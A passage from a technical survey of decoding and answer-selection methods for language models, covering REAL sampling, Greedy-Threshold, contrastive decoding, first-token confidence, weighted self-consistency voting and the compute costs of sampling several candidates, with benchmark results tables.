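In the main test, Pythia 6.9B continued sentences about facts, and the results were checked against Wikipedia. At the same level of variety, REAL sampling was more factual than ordinary top-p sampling and the other methods that only adjust the cutoff. In a human evaluation of 100 prompts, evaluators rated REAL sampling's continuations more factual than those of top-p sampling in 26% of judgements and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated its overall quality higher in 29.5% of judgements and lower in 17%, which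 was a statistically significant difference.

The paper reports that REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding beats greedy decoding on factuality. Contrastive decoding here subtracts a small model's scores from the large model's, so it can change how the tokens rank. Human judges preferred the combination to top-p sampling on factuality, 35.5% to 21.5%. But against contrastive decoding alone, it won 23.5% of judgements and lost 23%, so the judges found almost no factual benefit from adding REAL sampling. They didn't compare any method with greedy decoding.

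REAL sampling increased decoding time by about 11%, from 7.46 to 8.29 seconds, because it runs the small model at every step. The researchers expect the delay to become negligible if the two models run in parallel.

### Greedy-Threshold: no random draw when the model is unsure

Greedy-Threshold doesn't need a second model. If the most probable token has a probability below 0.3, the program takes that token. Otherwise it samples as usual. Li, Su and colleagues proposed the rule in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026) as a reversal of the common practice of allowing more variety when a model is uncertain.

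They argue that low confidence in a calculation usually means that the model can't identify a good next step, and seldom that several are equally good. To test this, they sampled from a small Qwen2.5 model only at steps where its confidence fell within a given range, and decoded greedily at all other steps. Sampling at the least confident steps didn't improve the majority answer over many attempts. Sampling at steps where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 helped most.

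The rule wouldn't affect the Pilgrims example, where the top token has a probability of 0.6. It applies only when probability is spread more thinly, for example over five tokens with probabilities of about 0.2 each.

The table shows the average accuracy of single answers. Big-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Greedy-Threshold |
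|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Big-Bench Hard | 17.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 48.7% | 55.2% |

The rule adds almost no computation, so even small gains are worth having. On GSM8K with majority voting over 32 answers, it added 2.0 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.4 for the one with 1.5 billion parameters. It changed the results of the 3-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models by at most 0.3 points, probably because larger models have fewer low-confidence steps. The rule also added little when the temperature was lowered to 0.6.

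Other ways of reducing randomness helped more. Min-p sampling, which drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, raised the smallest model's single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 17.3% to 25.3%. The paper's results tables don't include fully greedy decoding, which may have done better still. In tests by Song and colleagues, an older Qwen model of the same size scored 31.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 14.3% with sampling. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but for a single answer the obvious alternative to Greedy-Threshold is to decode greedily throughout. All these tests measure reasoning, so they don't establish that Greedy-Threshold makes factual statements more accurate.

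### Contrastive decoding compared with greedy decoding

Contrastive decoding shows how a comparison with sampling alone can mislead. In models that read images, it's a popular way to reduce mentions of objects that aren't in the picture. The program runs the model once on the real input and once on a version designed to cause mistakes, such as an image covered in noise. With the usual settings, each token's new score is

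$$z_{\text{new}}(v) = 2\,z(v) - z'(v)$$

where $z$ is the normal logit and $z'$ is the logit from the damaged input. A token that the model favours even without a clear view of the image is supposed to lose ground. Because the subtraction can promote absurd tokens, the methods also use a cutoff. They discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's original probability, which is the same rule as min-p sampling above.

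*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, published in July 2026, separated the effects of the subtraction and the cutoff. Three models described 500 photographs at a sampling temperature of 1. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture. VCD adds noise to the image, and SID keeps only its least informative parts.

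| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff without subtraction | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest error rate for every model. For Qwen and InternVL, the cutoff did better without SID's subtraction, so the subtraction made the descriptions less accurate. A comparison with plain sampling alone doesn't show this, because SID had a lower error rate than plain sampling for all three models.

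SID on LLaVA was the only case in which a contrastive method beat the cutoff alone. To check whether the subtraction had found real errors, the researchers replaced it with random noise of similar size. The error rate was 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with SID. For VCD, the same replacement lowered the error rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

A separate experiment used 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. LLaVA answered 85.5% correctly with greedy decoding, and the three contrastive methods tested scored between 85.0% and 85.9%. Adding the same number to the score for "yes" on every question raised accuracy to 86.9%, although this adjustment uses no information from the images. The researchers chose the number using the same questions, which slightly inflates the 86.9% figure. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) had already attributed contrastive decoding's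 gains on this benchmark to a general shift in the answers and to the cutoff.

The contrastive methods in the photograph experiment sampled from the adjusted scores. The study didn't test a version that always took the token with the highest adjusted score, which would have been a useful comparison. It also covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and its error measure covers only 80 types of object.

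These results don't imply that confidence scores for factual text are equally uninformative. CoDec, DESCAPE and Monitoring Decoding all improve on greedy decoding, so a return to greedy decoding can't explain their gains. The noise test is still relevant to these methods, because a search procedure can change the results even when its score is uninformative. Ryu and colleagues ran a similar check by switching off DESCAPE's signal, and Xiong and colleagues ran one by rejecting reasoning steps at random.

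### Confidence from the first token of one answer

Sampling is also a common way to measure uncertainty, and one greedy answer may be enough for that too. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, calculate confidence from the first meaningful token of a greedy answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

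$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i$$

where $\tilde p_i$ are the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.81.

The researchers compared this score with agreement between the greedy answer and ten sampled ones, measured by either exact wording or meaning. They tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. The table shows the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

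| Confidence score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

Gabriel and Wang describe the first-token score and agreement in meaning as roughly equal, because the first-token score was better by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and question set. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly capture the same uncertainty. The first-token score requires about one eleventh as much text generation and no comparison of meanings. The result may not extend to long answers, where the first token gives little information about later claims.

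Detecting a probable error doesn't supply a better answer. Like semantic entropy, the first-token score measures how unsure the model is about the question, so it can't rank candidate answers. It also misses mistakes the model is confident about.

Gabriel and Wang suggest using a low confidence score to trigger a refusal, a search for documents or a human check. A program could also use the score to decide when to generate more candidates, accepting the greedy answer when confidence is high. They didn't test this second use, and the program would still need another score to choose among the candidates.

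## Voting over whole answers, with and without confidence weights

The simplest way to choose among several whole answers is to count votes, which needs no separate confidence score. Self-consistency counts votes for the final answers, regardless of the reasoning behind them. The method relies on correct reasoning repeatedly reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) compared a vote over eight samples with greedy decoding. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L from 85.7% to 90.4%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 73.4% to 78.5%. A single sample picked at random was less accurate than greedy decoding, scoring 82.9% with PaLM 2-L and 68.5% with GPT-3.5.

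### When the majority is right

Suppose four of ten samples give the right answer. If the six wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins with four votes to one for each of the others. If all six are "Plymouth", the right answer loses six to four. The model is right equally often in both cases, but its mistakes are distributed differently.

Drawing more samples makes a vote more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. Taubenfeld and colleagues worked out the case with one right answer and one wrong one. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a vote over 40 samples is right about 90% of the time. By symmetry, if each sample is right 40% of the time, the same vote is right only about 10% of the time, so a single sample is more accurate. When the mistakes are scattered across many different answers, the right answer can win with only 20% of the samples.

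Voting finds the final answer to which the model gives the highest total probability. In a calculation, many solutions can end in the same number, and greedy decoding follows only one of them. For a short factual answer without reasoning, greedy decoding usually already returns the most probable answer, so voting helps less.

### Letting the model find the consensus

Universal self-consistency extends voting to open-ended answers by putting all the samples into one prompt and instructing the same model to select the most consistent one. In one of the paper's examples, each sample gives a different list, and the model selects the list whose entries appear most often in the others.

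On two sets of mathematics problems, this method came within 0.7 points of ordinary vote counting for both models. On TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L's answers were truthful 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding and 62.9% for a random sample. The share of informative answers also rose, from 95.1% with greedy decoding to 99.0%, so the model didn't become more truthful by giving less informative answers. GPT-3.5's truthfulness rose less, from 79.8% to 82.5%.

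The method depends on the model's ability to read and count. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of samples from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell. They attribute the drop to the longer prompt and to counting errors. In Chang and colleagues' tests with small models, the method beat greedy decoding in only six of twelve cases.

### Weighting the votes

Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), the method that Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed, gives more confident answers a larger vote. It first converts the confidence scores $c_1, \dots, c_m$ of the $m$ samples into weights that add up to 1:

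$$\tilde c_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\,\tilde c_i$$

The setting $T$ controls how much confidence matters. When $T$ is very large, all the weights are equal and the method is a plain majority vote. When $T$ is close to zero, the most confident answer gets all the weight, as in best-of-N.

Take five invented samples, three for Plymouth with a confidence of 0.5 and two for Provincetown with 0.8. With $T = 0.5$, the weights change the winner:

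| Answer | Votes | Confidence | Weight of each vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Provincetown | 2 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

With $T = 1$, Plymouth would still win. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore tuned $T$ separately for each model and type of score, using a tenth of the questions.

On about 17,000 questions, with models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, P(True) gave the best results. A weighted vote over ten samples matched a plain vote over 18.6, using 46% fewer samples, and a weighted vote over five matched a plain vote over 8.4, using 41% fewer. These reductions correspond to small differences in accuracy because a plain vote improves slowly after the first few samples. When both methods used ten samples, the weighted vote's accuracy was 1.1% higher in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70.0% to 70.8%.

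The study also tested two simpler ways of using the same score. For each, the table shows the relative change in accuracy from a plain vote over the same number of samples, and the number of plain votes needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Rule | Five samples | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Return the most confident answer | −1.9% (4.5 votes) | −4.5% (5.4 votes) |
| Use confidence only to break ties | +1.3% (6.8 votes) | +0.7% (13.9 votes) |
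| Weighted vote | +1.6% (8.4 votes) | +1.1% (18.6 votes) |

Breaking ties, which are common with so few votes, is thus enough to get more than half of the saving. Returning the most confident answer did worse than ignoring confidence, and the gap grew with the number of samples.

### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

Confidence can also determine when to stop sampling. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, treat each answer and its confidence as a piece of evidence. If $R_t$ is the answer on draw $t$ and $C_t$ its confidence, each candidate answer $a$ gets the score

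$$s_a = \prod_{t:\,R_t = a} C_t \ \prod_{t:\,R_t \neq a} \frac{1 - C_t}{K - 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of different answers so far, plus one for any answer not yet seen. Dividing by the sum of the scores turns them into something like probabilities. Sampling stops when the largest exceeds a threshold, or when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the first sample is Provincetown, with a confidence of 0.9. If the second sample is also Provincetown, with a confidence of 0.8, the scores are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Provincetown and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for everything else. Provincetown's share is 97%, so the program stops after two samples. If the second sample is instead Plymouth, with a confidence of 0.6, Provincetown's share is 82% and sampling continues.

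In tests with two seven-billion-parameter models, the most efficient version used an average of 6.7 samples instead of 16 and scored 0.4 points below a plain vote. A rule that ignores confidence and stops once the samples agree sufficiently needed 8.6 samples for about the same accuracy, so roughly four fifths of the saving doesn't depend on confidence. The researchers selected the thresholds they report by comparing accuracy with that of plain voting, apparently on the test questions, so a threshold fixed in advance could do worse.

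On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method used 12.4 samples and lost 2.1 points. Aghazadeh and colleagues explain that confidence hardly separates right from wrong answers there. They also prove that, with enough samples, the rule settles on the right answer if that answer gains more evidence per sample than each wrong one. If a wrong answer gains more, the right answer's share shrinks to zero.

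### 280 comparisons with a plain vote

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found no reliable benefit from confidence weights. The study tested eight open models, counting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B twice because each ran with its reasoning mode on and off. The others were two Olmo 3 models and two Gemma 3 models. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three competition mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

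Althoubi tested seven ways to weight the votes. Six used one signal each: a probe, the entropy of the answer's tokens, their log-probability, the length of the response, agreement with the other samples, and the number of hedging expressions such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six. Testing each method on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote.

With that many comparisons, about 14 would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if the weights had no effect. Only five were, and none remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of the 65,576 combinations of problem, model and method. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

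If the plain vote was right in the remaining 43.7%, the weights corrected about 569 answers and made about 441 wrong, for a net gain of 128 answers, or 0.2 percentage points. One of the seven methods could hardly have contributed, because weighting votes by agreement only strengthens an existing majority.

The separate tests could not have detected a gain this small. At the average rate of disagreement, the two votes would differ on about eight of the 500 problems in MATH-500, the largest benchmark. Even if the weighted vote were correct on all eight, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 256. After correction for multiple tests, the strongest of the 280 results would need a probability of 1 in 5,600 or lower. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative and relies more on how rarely the two votes differ. The study is good evidence that these weights rarely matter,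 but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

### Why the results differ

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran a much more sensitive test, pooling about 150,000 model-question pairs, and found an average gain of 1.03% (interval 0.96 to 1.10). The interval is probably too narrow because it treats nine models' answers to the same question as unrelated, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

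The number of samples doesn't explain the difference, since eight lies between five and ten. The tasks also overlap, as both studies include competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro. The models differ more, and Althoubi's got 84 to 96% of MATH-500 right with a single answer, which leaves few mistakes for any vote to correct.

The choice of score probably matters too. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) saved 46% of the samples at a budget of ten, while asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 saved only 10%. Althoubi computed a similar self-verification score but appears to have used a different probe for the weighted votes. Scaling also has an effect, since the saving from P(True) dropped from 46% to 32% without the tuned softmax.

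Aghazadeh and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy with fewer samples. This doesn't conflict with Althoubi's result, because Althoubi always used eight samples and so didn't test early stopping.

### The same score as a weight and as a selector

Zhou and colleagues compared several uses of certainty on the same 256 answers to each question. One of their scores, self-certainty, is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most probable tokens at each position. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability. In the weighted votes, each answer's weight depended on its rank by certainty. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five reasoning models.

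| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 83.4 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| Self-certainty as a vote weight | 85.8 | 81.6 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| Answer with the highest self-certainty | 80.9 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 73.9 |

Weighting each vote by self-certainty scored 0.9 points higher than the plain vote, but selecting the single answer with the highest self-certainty scored 4.9 points lower. Selection depends entirely on the highest of 256 scores, which may belong to an answer that merely contains many digits. In a weighted vote, the other 255 answers can outweigh it.

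A weighted vote can also pick the wrong answer when its confidence score is good. In Zhou and colleagues' example, four samples give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1, and a fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The score ranks the right answer first, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. An accurate weighted vote is weak evidence that its confidence score is good, since the accuracy may come mostly from how many samples agree.

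The average gain from weighting is also less reliable than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so 2.4 points is less than one problem per model. A related weight, based on certainty over the last 500 tokens, added 1.0 to 2.3 points for three of the models and almost nothing for the two most accurate. This fits Althoubi's finding that weights seldom help strong models.

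Zhou and colleagues also used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to generate. Together with the late weights, this gave 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens. However, a plain vote over 32 answers scored 78.3% with 12.5% of the tokens, so sampling fewer answers would have achieved most of that saving.

### Reasoning makes mistakes coincide

Althoubi's main experiment measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the probability that two of them, drawn at random, coincide is

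$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For the six wrong answers in the earlier example, this is 0 if all are different, 1 if all are Plymouth, and 0.4 if three are Plymouth and three are Boston.

The two Qwen3 models allowed a clean comparison because switching their reasoning mode on or off does not change their parameters. The table shows the change from off to on. "Mostly wrong" is the percentage of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

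| Problems | Coincidence, 8B | Coincidence, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4 → 3.4 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8 → 17.0 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5 → 6.0 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0 → 33.9 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

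Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. This may be because models solve the easier problems when they reason, leaving only those with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where each mode produced at least two errors. Coincidence still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12. Several of these differences are uncertain because they rest on a few dozen problems, so the main evidence is their consistent direction.

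Reasoning models' wrong answers coincide more often, which should make voting less useful, but these models also got far fewer problems mostly wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the errors that a single sample would make, both for the four reasoning models and for the four others. On problems that a model usually but not always got wrong, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

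### A signal that changes direction

Switching reasoning on may also change how a confidence signal relates to correctness. Althoubi fitted a formula that uses all six signals to predict whether an answer is right. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the coefficient on the log-probability of the answer's tokens was +0.129, so higher certainty raised the predicted chance of being right. With reasoning, the coefficient was −0.176, so higher certainty lowered it.

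Althoubi's explanation is that a chain of reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it. After "so the total is 12", the model will almost certainly write 12 as its final answer, whether or not the calculation is correct. The probability of the final token then measures how strongly the reasoning determined the answer.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. Althoubi claims it only for the 8B model, since the coefficient was negative in both modes for Qwen3-32B. The coefficients have no error margins, and each depends on the other five signals in the formula. If agreement already captures most of the information log-probability gives about correctness, log-probability's coefficient can be negative even when higher log-probability, taken alone, predicts correct answers.

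Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that certainty about the answer is still a good sign on its own. They tested five models, all of which reason, and measured certainty by the gap between the first and twentieth most probable tokens. Over the final answer's tokens, this score separated right from wrong responses to the same question with an average AUROC of 0.63. For four of the five models, including both Qwen3 models, the answer's tokens worked better than the reasoning or the closing summary. A developer should still check a score's direction again after switching reasoning on.

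### Mistakes in every sample

No weighting can help when all the samples agree on a wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), using TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

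The table shows how well several scores separated each type of error from correct answers. Each range covers the AUROCs of four models on the two question sets.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
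| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance here because these errors have zero entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less certain. The model's activations contain more information, but a probe's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on the other question set.

A second model helped because different models rarely make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The second model was usually larger than the first, so some of the benefit could come from its size. But even a smaller Llama model, with three billion parameters, slightly raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, from 0.825 to 0.845.

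A model can get all 15 samples wrong even when it gives the right answer some probability. If a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.83 and the right one 0.17, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.96 and 0.04. All 15 samples will then be wrong 54% of the time. Tan and colleagues chose a common setting, but a higher temperature would have reclassified some of these errors.

### Recall of facts

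Most evidence on weighted voting comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can match final answers exactly. Exact matching is harder for factual answers.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, tested two sets of factual questions along with MATH500. PopQA asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts, here without access to documents. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step before each answer. Instead of a single confidence score, the researchers trained a small ranking model on five features of each candidate answer:

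- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- its closeness in meaning to the other answers
- its length
- whether each step of the reasoning behind it stays on topic
- whether different samples reach it through similar steps

With five samples, the ranker's accuracy was higher than a plain vote's by 6.1% on PopQA, 6.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on MATH500, in relative terms. With 99 samples, the relative gains were 6.8%, 8.0% and 3.6%. On PopQA, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote was with 99. The ranker was also more accurate than CISC on PopQA and HotpotQA at every sample count tested.

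So choosing better among samples can improve factual answers, and by more than CISC gained on reasoning tasks. But part of this gain may come from handling differences in wording. If a plain vote counts "Provincetown" and "Provincetown, Massachusetts" separately, a ranker that measures closeness in meaning can recover the split votes without any information about which place is right. Marina and colleagues also count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. This favours longer answers, and the ranker can use length as a feature.

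### Choices within an answer

Methods that choose a token or a sentence usually keep only the highest-scoring candidate. In tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, this was the least accurate way to use confidence. This finding applies most directly to methods that sample many candidates and rank them by confidence alone. It applies less directly to CoDec, which considers only the seven most probable tokens and includes their probabilities in the score.

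A token's probability is the share of votes it would get in a very large sample, so CoDec can be compared with a weighted vote. In the earlier example, Plymouth had a probability of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4, and Provincetown had 0.3 and 0.8. A vote weighted by these confidences would be a tie, because 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.3 × 0.8 are both 0.24. CoDec instead adds probability and confidence, with most of the weight on confidence, and chooses Provincetown. It therefore relies more on the confidence score than a weighted vote would, and a wrong score does more harm to its accuracy.

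Choosing between tokens can correct some of the mistakes that appear in every sample. A right answer with a probability of 0.04 will often be missing from 15 samples, but it can be among the seven most probable tokens. To beat a wrong token with a probability of 0.96, it would need a confidence lead of about 0.40. None of these studies measured how often a score gives the right token that large a lead. Tan and colleagues used their probes to compare answers to different questions, not two candidates for the same question.

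## What the extra candidates cost

CoDec's seven candidate tokens and a vote over seven answers both make the model process about seven times as much text as greedy decoding. The added wait for the user depends on which parts of the work can run in parallel and how busy the machine is.

### The work behind each finished token

Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 16 billion for a model with eight billion parameters. One forward pass can process tokens from many candidates as a batch, so the table counts both the tokens processed, which determine the amount of arithmetic, and the passes that must run one after another, which determine the wait. The counts are estimates based on each method's procedure and assume that competing candidates have the same length.

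| Design | Tokens processed per finished token | Successive passes per finished token | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 | None |
| CoDec, seven candidate tokens | 7, or 8 with the greedy answer | 1, or 2 if the greedy answer runs separately | A linear probe |
| DESCAPE, five partial answers | 5 | 1 | 60 probe scores per step |
| Sample and Select, five sentences | 5 | 1 | Counting shared words |
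| Vote over N whole answers | N | 1 | Comparing final answers |
| Integrative Decoding, k drafts | 2k | 2 | Reading k prompts that contain drafts |
| Monitoring Decoding | At least 1 small-model and 1 large-model token | At least 1 small and about 0.6 large | Searching for replacements |
| Redrawing after a failed check | About 1.4 if 70% of drafts pass | About 1.4 | Checking every draft |

For Llama, scoring all 60 candidates with DESCAPE's probe takes about 0.3% as much arithmetic as running the model on the five partial answers. Running the model on each of the 60, as CoDec does with its seven, would take twelve times as much arithmetic as running it on the five.

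The earlier estimate of 0.6 large-model passes per token for Monitoring Decoding with Llama-2 on TriviaQA understates the computation. The large model checks three tokens in one pass, but it must still process every token of the finished answer. The large model (70 billion parameters) needs ten times as much arithmetic per token as the small one (7 billion), so the total is at least eleven times that of greedy decoding with the small model.

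### One user or two hundred

To produce a token, a graphics processor has to read all the model's parameters from its memory. Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so reading the parameters takes 8 milliseconds. At the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for almost all of that time, and the processor can use them to compute seven candidates while reading the parameters only once.

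The processor also has to read the stored context. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that each token produces sets of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens need but don't change. Programs keep these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole text at every step. For each token, Llama-3-8B stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token, or 33 megabytes for a text of 250 tokens.

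The table applies these figures to a server that handles all its users' requests as one batch. Each user has a 250-token text, and each candidate has its own copy of the cache. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the time per step. All times are in milliseconds.

| Users | Candidates per user | Reading memory | Arithmetic | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
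| 1 | 7 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 7 | 30.9 | 71.8 | 71.8 |

Seven candidates slow an otherwise idle server by about 1% and a server with 20 users by 24%. With 200 users, each step takes 6.4 times as long, and output falls from about 17,700 finished tokens per second to 2,800. The slowdown is this large because the other users' requests were already using the spare arithmetic capacity.

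Real programs are slower than these ideal figures. On the RTX 3090 that Ryu and colleagues used, reading Llama's parameters should take about 17 milliseconds, but greedy decoding took 25. CoDec's measured slowdown of 15% on one A100 is far below sevenfold but larger than the ideal 1%, perhaps because the program copies caches and runs other code between passes.

### Stored context

Extra candidates can also fill the memory. After loading Llama-3-8B, an 80-gigabyte processor has about 64 gigabytes left. That is enough for 244 users with 2,000 tokens of context each, but only 34 if the program keeps seven copies of each user's context. Requests that don't fit have to wait, even if the processor could handle the arithmetic.

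Much of this copying is avoidable, because candidates can share the cache for any opening text they have in common. CoDec's seven versions differ only in their last token, so they could share almost the whole cache. The candidates in Sample and Select share everything up to the current sentence, and the partial answers in a beam search share whatever text they have in common. Whole answers share only the question, so they need separate caches from the first token that differs. Integrative Decoding needs the most space relative to the length of its answer, because each of its prompts contains a different draft.

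### Redrawing only after a failure

Suppose each draft of a sentence passes its check with probability $a$, independently of the others, and the program allows at most $M$ drafts. It always makes the first one, makes the second with probability $1-a$, the third with probability $(1-a)^2$, and so on. The expected number is

$$1 + (1-a) + \dots + (1-a)^{M-1} = \frac{1-(1-a)^M}{a}$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $M = 5$, this is $(1 - 0.00243)/0.7$, or about 1.4 drafts. All five drafts fail only 0.24% of the time.

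Failures are unlikely to be independent, however, because a model that lacks a fact tends to fail again. The next table keeps the first-draft pass rate at 70% but varies how the failures cluster.

| Chance that a draft passes | Average number of drafts | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every sentence | 1.43 | 0.24% |
| 90% for three quarters of sentences, 10% for the rest | 1.86 | 14.8% |
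| 100% for 70% of sentences, 0% for the rest | 2.20 | 30% |

Clustering moderately increases the average amount of computation, but it greatly increases how often the program runs out of attempts and has to stop, skip the sentence or accept a failed draft.

Xiong and colleagues' results for Self-Step Rejection show this clustering. Their adapter rejected 21% of Qwen's candidate steps. If rejections had been independent, about one step in 55,000 would have reached an eighth attempt, but one in 250 did. SHARS reduces the problem by moving on to a different claim after a rejection.

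The count of 1.4 drafts per sentence also leaves out the checks, which can take more work than the drafts. The earlier example used 30 short answers per sentence. If a sentence has 25 tokens and each short answer has five, then at 1.43 drafts per sentence the model writes about 36 tokens of drafts and 214 tokens of short answers for every 25 tokens it keeps. That is ten times the output of greedy decoding, which is at the low end of the range reported for SHARS, and it doesn't include writing the questions or comparing the answers. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, the semantic-entropy detector also has to load a separate entailment model.

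### Latency, computation and price

Latency is how long a user waits, total computation is how much work the machines do, and price is what a provider charges. On an idle machine, generating eight answers in parallel and taking a vote requires eight times as much computation as generating one answer, but takes only about as long as the longest of the eight. Generating two drafts one after the other requires only twice as much computation as one draft, but also takes twice as long.

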